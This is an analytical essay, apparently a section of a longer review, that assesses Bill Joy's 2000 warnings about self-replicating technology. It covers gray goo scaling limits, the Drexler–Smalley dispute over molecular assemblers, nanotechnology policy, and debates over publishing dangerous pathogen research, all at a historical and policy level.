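The chance to control the weapon then passed quickly. Oppenheimer helped write a report that proposed giving nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States submitted to the United Nations in 1946, but the UN never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

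This history supports Joy's claim that a project can outlive its original purpose, and it is a good example of scientists losing control over the use of their work. It is weaker evidence that momentum kept this project going, because the United States was still at war with Japan. The calculation about the atmosphere counts partly against him, since the physicists identified a danger to the whole world and worked out its size before they acted. The arms race, though risky, had not ended in extinction by the time Joy wrote.

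Joy admitted that his situation differed from that of the Manhattan Project scientists, and thought most of the differences made it worse. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well, keep the research in national laboratories and detect tests by their radioactivity. None of this would help much with genetics or nanotechnology. He also noted that the scientists of 2000, unlike the earlier ones, were not at war with an enemy that threatened their civilisation. He meant this as a criticism, since they were hurrying out of habit, desire and the pursuit of profit instead. It could equally be a reason for hope, because people may find it easier to give up some profit than to risk losing a war.

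### Two borrowed estimates of extinction

Joy cited other people's estimates of the risk of extinction rather than calculating his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through," though he conceded that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy gave no period for either estimate, which makes both hard to interpret. A 30% risk spread evenly over one century is about 0.36% a year, but over five centuries it is about 0.07% a year. Kurzweil's phrase implies only that the risk is below 50%, so it could mean 5% or 45%.

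Leslie's estimate also combined various possible dangers, so it doesn't isolate how much self-replicating technology adds to the risk. Joy noted in a footnote that the figure would be substantially higher for anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which holds that people should be reluctant to believe they are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. If humanity colonised the galaxy, everyone alive now would be in the earliest tiny fraction, so a very long future becomes harder to believe in. Leslie explained that this argument can only revise an existing estimate of the risk. The 30% therefore depends on his judgments about particular dangers, which Joy left out when he cited the figure.

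### Why Joy rejected shields

Some people hoped to continue the dangerous research and survive it by leaving Earth. Joy replied that most people would be left behind, and that the danger might follow those who left, since the probes that were supposed to carry humanity from star to star would themselves be self-replicating.

Joy argued against relying on defences. He began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought that local defences might let through only a few percent of the missiles, but had called a national shield nonsense. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He claimed that shields against genetic engineering and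 robotics would meet similar difficulties, and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

He gave no argument for that last claim, and missile defence is a poor model for it. If 2% of a thousand nuclear missiles get through, twenty cities may burn. A replicator, however, keeps spreading only while each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy. Suppose that each person with an engineered disease infects 1.8 others on average. A single case would then lead to about 127,000 new cases in the twentieth round of infection alone. Even a vaccine that prevented only half of all infections would bring the average down to 0.9, and an outbreak that began with one case would die out after about ten cases on average. The same vaccine would fail against a disease that each patient passed to five others, because each would still infect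 2.5 on average. So the value of a defence depends on both the replicator and the shield. An ordinary vaccine also can't attack the biosphere, as Drexler's machines might.

Joy made a better case against relying on defence when he spoke to Salon. He said that a defender needs reliability, while an attacker needs only overwhelming force. A burglar can walk down the street until he finds a house with a broken alarm, but each householder needs an alarm that works. Similarly, someone planning a plague could look for a disease that nobody had a vaccine for.

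### Joy's dated predictions

Joy put dates on several of his expectations in the essay and in the Salon interview.

| What Joy expected | By when | How confident he was |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics, with circuits made of single molecules, matures and becomes enormously lucrative | About 2010 | It "should" happen |
| Computers go on improving at the pace of Moore's law or faster | About 2030 | They "should be able to" |
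| Manufacturers can build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | 2030 | Likely |
| Someone could build an intelligent robot | 2030 | It seemed possible |
| A breakthrough makes assemblers feasible | About 2020 | Quite likely |
| Disturbed individuals can design new diseases and make them with their own computers | 2020 to 2030, "probably sooner" | Expected, unless society acts |

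The ambitious forecast about computing power supports several of the others. It requires power to double every eighteen months. If it doubled every two years, the gain by 2030 would be only about 33,000-fold. Until 1999 Joy had expected progress to slow around 2010, when chips would begin to reach physical limits. He changed his mind because of molecular electronics, so his confidence in the 2030 date depended on that technology arriving on time.

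Joy said of robots only that enough computing power would exist to make an intelligent one possible. He assumed that intelligence would follow from that power, although he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine when he designed software or processors. He gave no date for a catastrophe or for the last chance to regain control, which he said was approaching rapidly.

### Joy after the essay

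Joy told Salon that his fondest wish was for someone to show him he was totally wrong, and that nobody had. He soon published a short list of proposals in the *Washington Post*. In December 2001 he and Kurzweil recorded *Future Shock*, a Hoover Institution discussion of the same dangers. He left Sun in September 2003.

A few months later Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, asked him whether he had changed his mind. Joy stood by everything he had written, though he pointed out that *Wired* had chosen the title, and he wished people reading the essay online could tell his words from the Unabomber's. He thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people pay attention, but he was not sure they had learned the right lessons. He had written two book manuscripts but was holding back from publishing them. The first was a wake-up call, which no longer seemed to be the book people needed,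 and the second recommended remedies that did not satisfy him. He said investors kept putting money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics because they would not have to pay for the damage if something went wrong. He wanted scientists to police themselves, but expected them to accept limits only after a catastrophe.

Joy's forecast for computers was also more modest. He told Reiss that Moore's law had at least a decade left on conventional silicon, enough for a hundredfold gain. Half joking about when to retire, he named 2014 as the year it might stop being true. In 2000 he had expected the same pace to last until 2030.

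In 2005 Joy became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that had backed Sun. The following February, amid alarm about avian flu, the firm set up a $200 million fund for defence against pandemics and biological attack. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006) called the fund the first of its kind in the country and linked it to Joy's essay. The firm planned to spend the money over three years on detection, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs. By September, it had backed the vaccine maker Novavax, the drug company BioCryst and a rapid diagnostic technology.

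This money was for a shield, and Joy had partly changed his position since dismissing shields six years earlier as undesirable, unachievable or both. In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, a talk at the TED conference that same February, he called for sensible defences because no restriction would stop every disturbed person. He still thought that attackers had the advantage and that society would ultimately have to limit individuals' access to "pandemic power". He added that more technology could not solve a problem with the management of technology, in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*. In June, he made the same case for limiting access to dangerous information in *How much do we need to know?*, Huang's (2006) interview with him for *New Scientist*.

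The fund's later record was some evidence against Joy's original pessimism. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund*, published fourteen years after the fund began, found that several of its companies were working on COVID-19. The fund's partners had also helped create BARDA, a US government agency that was paying for coronavirus tests and vaccines. Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund, mainly because it had stopped raising small specialised ones. None of this tested defences against a disease designed to defeat them, which was the case Joy had in mind.

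Joy also invested in clean energy. DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?* (2017) reported that he expected batteries from the start-up Ionic Materials to be cheaper, safer and more efficient than existing ones.

Joy seems to have said little in public about the AI systems of the 2020s. *50 Years of Advancements*, an invitation from CSGE, a group of entrepreneurial computer science graduate students at Berkeley, includes his abstract for a talk on computing from 1975 to 2025 and beyond. BOOST25, an event in Bologna, listed the same talk. The invitation describes him as the author of the *Wired* essay and as an investor in, and unpaid adviser to, the company Nodra.AI. In the abstract, Joy looked back on his arrival at Berkeley and repeated the old joke that it is hard to make predictions, especially about the future. He promised thoughts on managing technology, on climate change and on the future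 of AI computing, but did not indicate whether he still held the fears of 2000.

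## The fear of runaway self-replicating nanomachines

Joy took most of what he wrote about nanotechnology's dangers from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), but the fear was older. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists writers in every decade since the 1910s who worried that self-replicating machines might get out of control or displace living things. Drexler added a design for such a machine and an estimate of how fast it would multiply.

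### From the assembler to gray goo

Drexler compared his assembler to a factory smaller than a living cell, in a description that Freitas and Merkle reprint. It is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape whose pattern of bumps controls where the arm moves and which tool it uses. Conveyors bring in energy and small groups of atoms. The arm moves each group into place on an unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction bonds it. Drexler expected the arm to work very fast because it would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm. He also pointed out that some enzymes, the molecules that speed up reactions in living cells, already process almost a million molecules a second.

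An assembler that copied itself would need more arms, machinery to process its chemicals, and probably a simple computer. Drexler estimated that the whole system would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. Working at a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long bacteria take in good conditions.

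Drexler then imagined one such machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for the original to build 36 copies. But the copies also build copies, so the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. These machines would still be hard to see, since together they would weigh about 1.4 milligrams if they consisted mostly of carbon. Thirty more doublings, which take a little over eight hours, would bring the weight to about a tonne and a half.

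The machines in the bottle would stop when the chemicals ran out, so Drexler's gray goo scenario required replicators that could feed themselves outdoors. He described artificial "plants" with inedible leaves that might crowd out real plants, and tough "bacteria" that could live on anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Joy quoted the passage and added that this could begin with a simple laboratory accident.

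Moving from the bottle to a forest is harder than the doubling arithmetic suggests. In the bottle, a machine receives the right molecules already dissolved, but in a forest it would have to break down wood, leaves and insects, extract the atoms it could use, get rid of the rest and survive the weather.

### What the doubling leaves out

Each doubling uses about as much material as all the earlier ones together. If the bottle held a kilogram of usable chemicals, the machines would use it up in a little over fifteen hours. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to work out what would limit such machines outdoors. He was a research scientist at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to develop assemblers, and he cited Joy's essay among the discussions that had made such a study necessary. He called gray goo "global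 ecophagy", meaning the eating of the living environment.

He put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23% of it carbon. Carbon was also the main ingredient of many of the machines Drexler had designed. He thought the smallest machine able to live on any kind of organism would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else held them back, the descendants of one such machine would convert the whole biosphere in about two hours.

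Drexler's designs for self-replicating machines used sulphur as well as carbon. Sulphur is scarce in both organisms and rocks, and waiting for enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long. With the longest delay, a machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds in a bottle of the right chemicals would need more than eleven hours, so after ten hours there would still be only one. Designers might avoid this by using more common elements. Energy would be less of a problem at first, because the plants and animals on a square metre of land store about ten times as much energy as sunlight brings to it in an eight-hour day. But diamond-like machines contain more energy than the flesh and wood they are made from, so they might run out of fuel before they had used all the carbon.

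Self-replicating nanomachines would spread more slowly after an accident than after a planned attack. Wind would carry them at about ten metres a second, so machines that escaped from one laboratory would need about a month to spread around the world. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to about 40 minutes.

Freitas found that waste heat would limit the machines' speed more tightly. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of product would give off about 100 million joules, more than twice as much heat as burning a kilogram of petrol. The early generations are too small for this to matter, but the last doubling produces half of all the machines and therefore half of all the heat. If that doubling took only 100 seconds, the heat would burn the material the machines were consuming.

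The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. For any given temperature, this sets a minimum time for the last doubling:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat that the last doubling gives off, R is the Earth's radius, and T is the average surface temperature in kelvins. S is the rate at which the surface absorbs sunlight, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. The term 4πR²εσT⁴ is the rate at which the Earth radiates heat at that temperature. Subtracting the absorbed sunlight gives the rate at which the Earth can get rid of the machines' heat.

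At 100 MJ per kilogram and a warming of about 4°C, the process would take around 20 months. If the machines let the average temperature rise to 27°C, they would reach the heat limit at 0.001% of the mass of living things. They could grow exponentially to that point within hours, but the remaining 17 doublings before their food ran out would take about seven months.

Freitas also argued that satellites with infrared cameras would detect hot spots from the heat of machines that copied themselves quickly, and that slower copying would give people many months to respond. Very slow machines would have to eat between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace natural regrowth.

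This protection depends on the machines being inefficient. Drexler had calculated that they might in principle give off only 0.1 MJ of heat per kilogram, a thousandth as much. The last doubling could then take about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming, or about 17 minutes if the temperature rose until water boiled. Freitas replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient, and that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

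He also considered machines that would grow somewhere other than on living things, and an attack by people who wanted to avoid detection.

| Scenario | What the machines live on | Speed | What would reveal them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray plankton | Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide in the sea, before they move to land | No estimate for the whole process | A slight warming near the seabed, after they had used less than a billionth of the sea's carbon |
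| Gray dust | Gases in the air, with sunlight for energy | They block all sunlight after two days | A 1% dimming of the sun, about three and a half hours before darkness, or dust monitors much earlier |
| Gray lichen | Minerals on the surface of rocks, with sunlight for energy | 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things | Regular sampling of soil and rock |
| Deliberate attack | Living things, in which the machines multiply unnoticed before they destroy anything | Depends on how many there are when the attack begins | Small robots that inspect cells |

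Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every one of these early enough for an effective defence. This is optimistic for gray dust, because three and a half hours is very little time to respond. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive nanorobots from each of a million sites. Together they would carry a net covering the whole sky, and one sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. Against a deliberate attack, he calculated that 10²¹ robots could inspect every plant and animal cell about once a year. All these defenders are as hypothetical as the attackers, and somebody would have to build them before any attack. Joy's worry that such an immune system might attack the biosphere would also apply to them, although Freitas listed telling friend from foe as a subject for research.

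His case against an accident is stronger. A machine that could eat any living thing would need so many complicated parts that people could make one only through a long, deliberate effort, or by running experiments meant to evolve artificial life. He saw a greater near-term risk in much simpler replicators that ate a single uniform material, such as the rubber of tyres or the asphalt of roads. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with replicators that forage for themselves, except for computer simulations and for biological experiments, which already had rules.

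### Whether anyone could build an assembler

Freitas assumed that assemblers could work, but Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, did not. Smalley, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon), published an article in *Scientific American* in September 2001 on how soon such robots would arrive. The answer given was "never", according to the article's subtitle, which the Foresight Institute cites in full.

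Smalley's objections became known as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site, with a finger for each. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into such a small space. An atom might also stick to the finger holding it, preventing the machine from releasing it in the right place.

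Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three more letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and the molecule's own bonds would keep its atoms together. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

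Smalley apologised for any misrepresentation and then responded to the comparison with enzymes. He agreed that assemblers could do precise chemistry if they used something like enzymes, but asked where a self-replicating machine would get them and how it would notice when one was damaged. He also wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. A machine that used them, he argued, would have the weaknesses of living things and could make little that living things do not. A machine without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

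Drexler answered that he was thinking of a factory that would use conveyors and positioning devices, rather than enzymes or living cells, to bring molecules together in a dry, controlled space. In a liquid, molecules bump into whatever is nearby, so chemists have to rely on differences in how readily they react. A machine could keep a molecule away from everything except its intended partner and hold the two at the best angle while they collided repeatedly. Drexler thought that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer. For the supporting calculations, he referred Smalley to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*.

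Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but not the one the builder wanted, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and he thought only something very like an enzyme, surrounded by liquid, could guide them. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," and described a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half of the 30 best essays they had written beforehand assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried.

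Neither Smalley nor Drexler answered the other's best question. Smalley had asked what the new chemistry would be, and Drexler did not describe a specific tool that would carry out a specific reaction. He said that when a reaction gave the wrong product, the builder should change the conditions or make something else, which is sensible advice but doesn't show how much a builder could eventually make. Smalley asserted that very few reactions would work, but he gave no calculation to support this. His claim about water was also too strong, because Alexander Klibanov at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water.

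Drexler's supporters thought he had won the scientific argument. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that in a dozen years nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. Years later the economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, judged that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. But a design that nobody has refuted can still be impossible to build, or take a century. Drexler admitted that a factory of this kind would require several stages of engineering and a coordinated effort, which nobody had begun.

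The dispute also has an implication for gray goo that neither man stressed. If Smalley was right, a working replicator would have to be wet and would closely resemble a living cell. That would rule out Drexler's diamond-hard "bacteria", but it would not reduce the danger from actual bacteria.

### Factories that stay where they are

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that making useful products would not require free-living replicators. The Institute of Physics, which published the journal the paper appeared in, announced it in a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

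They proposed a factory that would fit on a desk. Tiny fixed devices inside it would join molecules into small parts, larger devices would join these into bigger parts, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's illustration of how few stages this takes. If a robot builds a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and the pattern continues, only ten levels of assembly separate the car from its molecules. None of the devices could copy itself, move about or find food. They would work only with the chemicals, power and instructions the factory supplied.

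A free-living replicator, by contrast, would have to carry its own instructions, chemical processing equipment and means of moving around. This extra machinery would make it harder to design and slower at making anything else. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering work, and he called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He said researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier. So when Joy became alarmed in 1999 and went back to Drexler's 1986 book, Drexler had already started to abandon the design that frightened Joy.

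Exponential growth remains possible in this scheme. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* estimates that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in one hour. At that rate, one factory could become almost 17 million in a day if people kept providing space, power and prepared chemicals for all of them. Growth would stop without these supplies, so a factory left in a forest would not copy itself.

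The argument about incentives is a good answer to fears of an accident but a weaker one to fears of malice. A manufacturer has no use for a machine that consumes forests, but someone who wanted to destroy forests might want one. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, and Phoenix said that gray goo could result only from deliberate and difficult engineering.

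They thought people should worry much more about what the factories would produce. A country with such factories could make powerful weapons in enormous numbers, none of which would need to replicate, and its rivals would want the same ability. Phoenix feared an unstable arms race and a devastating war. Drexler likewise thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use the technology as they competed for wealth and power. Yet he had used the same reasoning that starts arms races when he told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament.

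Drexler later wished he had picked a duller name than "grey goo" and had sooner presented nanotechnology as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the technology's benefits without its risks.

### Gray goo in politics

Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* is about swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve and infect people. The University of Toronto Magazine traces its premise to Drexler's scenario. At the time, governments were putting large sums into "nanotechnology", a word that had come to cover new materials, coatings and electronics that had almost nothing to do with assemblers. Smalley, who had campaigned for this funding in the United States, feared that talk of nanobots would turn the public against the whole field.

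In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that had earlier opposed genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group discussed runaway replicators, but its main argument was that companies were already selling products containing extremely small particles before anyone had properly studied their effects on the body or the environment.

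Prince Charles read the group's report, and that April British newspapers wrote that he wanted scientists to discuss the risks, under headlines saying he feared gray goo. In a July 2004 article, he wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. But he thought scientists should study the risks of nanotechnology more carefully and listen to public concern.

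The British government had meanwhile asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their working group, chaired by the engineer Ann Dowling, reported at the end of July 2004. It had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanorobots in the foreseeable future, and was more concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which workers might breathe in. It recommended that factories and laboratories treat these as hazardous, and that regulators treat them as new substances even when the same chemical was already in use in a coarser form. The working group rejected the moratorium that the ETC Group wanted, but it took seriously that organization's less famous worry about nanoparticles.

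US President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003, two days after the issue date of the magazine that carried the Drexler and Smalley letters. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The New Atlantis reported that when lawmakers talked about the industrial promise of nanotechnology, they had in mind Drexler's version rather than products such as stain-free trousers. Researchers in the fields that received the money mostly agreed with Smalley.

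The act also required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the technical feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". An earlier version of the bill had specified molecular manufacturing instead. The change mattered because the self-assembly of molecules in a liquid is ordinary chemistry, and nobody doubted that it occurs. A separate clause called for a study of responsible development, including whether self-replicating machines needed standards or guidelines.

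The council's committee examined Drexler's proposals anyway. Its report appeared in 2006, after Smalley's death in October 2005, and endorsed neither side. The committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such factories but held that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. This was a fair judgment on the letters of 2003, in which Drexler and Smalley had argued, with no experiments to settle the matter, about which reactions would work.

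### What chemists have built since

Chemists have made much progress with molecular machines, mostly in liquids and by methods closer to Smalley's kind of chemistry than to Drexler's factory. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules with parts that move in a controlled way, including a motor that spins when light shines on it. In 2017 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described a molecule with an arm that carries a second molecule between two reactive sites. By changing the order of the steps, the chemists could make any one of four products. The Foresight Institute has pointed to this group's work as progress toward a machine that can make anything. The work shows that a molecule can hold another in position and affect how it reacts, but the chemists had to add the right chemicals at each step, and the machine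 cannot build another arm.

Artificial replicators exist too, and they depend heavily on the people who tend them. In 2017 researchers at New York University made small rafts of folded DNA that served as templates for more rafts, and the population doubled in each cycle. The researchers supplied the finished pieces and drove every cycle with heat and ultraviolet light. In 2021 an American team showed that small clusters of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, which grew into new clusters that did the same. This lasted a few generations at most, in a dish full of loose frog cells.

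In 2026, Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge, England, reported an even simpler system, a strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) only 45 units long. The strand can make a copy of itself and, in a separate reaction, the complementary strand that serves as the template for the copy. Both reactions need ready-made pieces of RNA and a slush of ice and salt, and each had yielded only about 0.2% after 72 days. Drexler's imaginary replicator could have doubled more than 6,000 times in the same period. None of these systems could obtain its own raw materials outside a laboratory.

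Joy wrote in April 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". On any ordinary reading, the forecast failed, though Joy had not claimed to be certain, and someone who calls an event quite likely will sometimes be wrong. April 2020 passed without the breakthrough, and by late 2026 nobody had announced a machine that could build a wide range of products molecule by molecule, let alone build itself. Leigh's arm does not fit the forecast, because it is a molecule with four possible products and Joy was writing about a technology that could destroy the biosphere.

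Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted a slightly later date. He expected molecular assembly to provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s, but most of that decade has passed without such tools.

One weakness in Joy's forecast was its reliance on molecular electronics, whose profits he expected to draw investment into nanotechnology as a whole. Those profits never came, and manufacturers still make their processors from silicon. Even if they had, a molecule that works as a switch does not pick up other molecules and put them together, so investors would still have had to fund research into the chemistry that Smalley asked Drexler about.

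## Engineered organisms and the spread of dangerous knowledge

A virus already does most of what people feared from a runaway assembler. It copies itself inside living cells, using their raw materials, and spreads to new hosts. Genetics was therefore the only one of Joy's three fields where nobody had to invent self-replication. It also offers the best test of his claim about all three, that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." If he was right, one research paper could enable a small group to create a plague. Scientists have argued over several papers for this reason.

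### Mousepox, the 1918 flu and bird flu

The first of these disputes began within a year of Joy's essay. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added a gene that affects the immune system to mousepox, and the altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so people worried that someone could alter smallpox to resist the vaccine in the same way.

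*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the arguments that followed. The Australian government thought it safer to publish, because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Opponents said that smallpox kills 30% of the people it infects, and that information about altering it could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution said that experts could have predicted the result, so nobody should have attempted the work. The researchers published in 2001. Some experts later credited them with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

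If experts could have predicted the result, withholding the paper would have kept little from them, though it might still have kept a good deal from amateurs. Lewis and colleagues argue more generally that publishing easy discoveries mostly helps defenders when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because such attackers probably know them already. If the attackers are instead numerous and unskilled, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery themselves. Joy feared this second kind of attacker, so his argument for secrecy covers more research than a government worried only about rival states would want to restrict.

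Other papers soon raised the same problem, including one on making poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order supplies. The US Congress asked the National Research Council to study such work, and the council's 2004 report led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (Resnik, 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). The board could advise scientists and journals but not forbid them to publish.

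In October 2005 government and university scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed an estimated 20 to 50 million people. *Science* published the reconstruction, and *Nature* published the last three of the virus's gene sequences. According to *Researchers Reconstruct 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus; Effort Designed to Advance Preparedness* (2005), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the board had reviewed both papers and unanimously supported publication so that other scientists could check the findings and work on tests, treatments and preventive measures. CDC director Julie Gerberding and Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, argued that the results could help scientists spot dangerous changes in the bird flu then spreading in Asia. In CIDRAP's *Scientists recreate 1918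 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1*, Rutgers University bacteriologist Richard Ebright objected that the researchers had built perhaps the most effective biological weapon then known and had given others the procedures for building it.

Joy and Kurzweil joined the opponents on 17 October with a *New York Times* article, "Recipe for Destruction". They had disagreed for five years about how much research to give up, but they agreed that publishing this genome was extremely foolish. They called the genome the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb because an attacker would need no plutonium or enriched uranium and the virus could kill far more people. They wanted scientists to publish the useful insights without the full sequence, and to share the sequence only with researchers who gave security assurances. They also called for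 a large programme to develop defences against viruses. Joy's investment firm announced its pandemic fund four months later.

The article was more careful than Joy's earlier essay, because he and Kurzweil granted that making the virus from scratch would be difficult, though far from impossible. The comparison with the bomb is sound for raw materials, but they said little about how many people had the skill to use the sequence. They also admitted that it was too late to withdraw the sequence.

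Later research with the reconstructed virus brought some reassurance. In 2010 scientists reported that the vaccine against the 2009 flu pandemic also protected mice from the 1918 virus. Supporters of publication can count this as a benefit, although a small group of approved laboratories, of the kind Joy and Kurzweil proposed, might have discovered it too.

The board was less united over H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but killed many of those it infected. Laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. That is 59%, though the virologist Peter Palese objected that the count missed people who were infected without falling seriously ill. The virus did not spread readily from person to person, but Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands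 and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use in place of people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier describing his version as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

In late 2011 the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers only after removing details that would help someone repeat the experiments, because it had concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. Its chair said that scientists with a legitimate need should still get the details. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials had to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain. Some opponents thought the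 laboratories should never have done the work, because they were creating the danger they claimed to be studying.

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause that eventually lasted a year. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how the board then reversed itself. In March it voted for full publication of revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for the other. The majority no longer thought the papers would give an attacker immediate help. The selective sharing the board had first recommended, much like the scheme Joy and Kurzweil had proposed in 2005, also proved impractical, because nobody had a working system for deciding who should receive the missing details. Both papers appeared in full that year.

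In 2013, a team that believed it had found a new type of botulinum toxin published its findings without the genetic sequence, because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against the toxin. Withholding the sequence also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of them obtained samples, they contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it first seemed.

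No publicly reported attack has drawn on the mousepox, 1918 or H5N1 papers. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show whether people who wanted to use the papers lacked the skill or hardly anyone wanted to.

### What a published genome leaves out

The main objection to Joy's claim is that people need more than information to make a biological weapon. They also need equipment, money, a functioning organisation and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, a new laboratory worker may follow a protocol exactly and still find that the cells die, while a colleague succeeds without being able to explain what she did differently.

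The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example, because it had plenty of money, some scientific training and a leader who wanted mass death. In the early 1990s it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax weapons. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from its building in Tokyo but killed nobody. The strain was a harmless one that vets use to vaccinate animals. Aum had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

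Part of that failure was ignorance, which better information might have cured. The Soviet weapons programme is stronger evidence that skill matters, because it had tens of thousands of workers and all the information it needed. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that a new Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan took years to succeed, even with written protocols and experienced staff from elsewhere. Secrecy made this worse by keeping scientists from learning from one another, and a terrorist group has to be at least as secretive. But the Soviet programme, which breached the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, did overcome these difficulties, so the barrier there was time and money.

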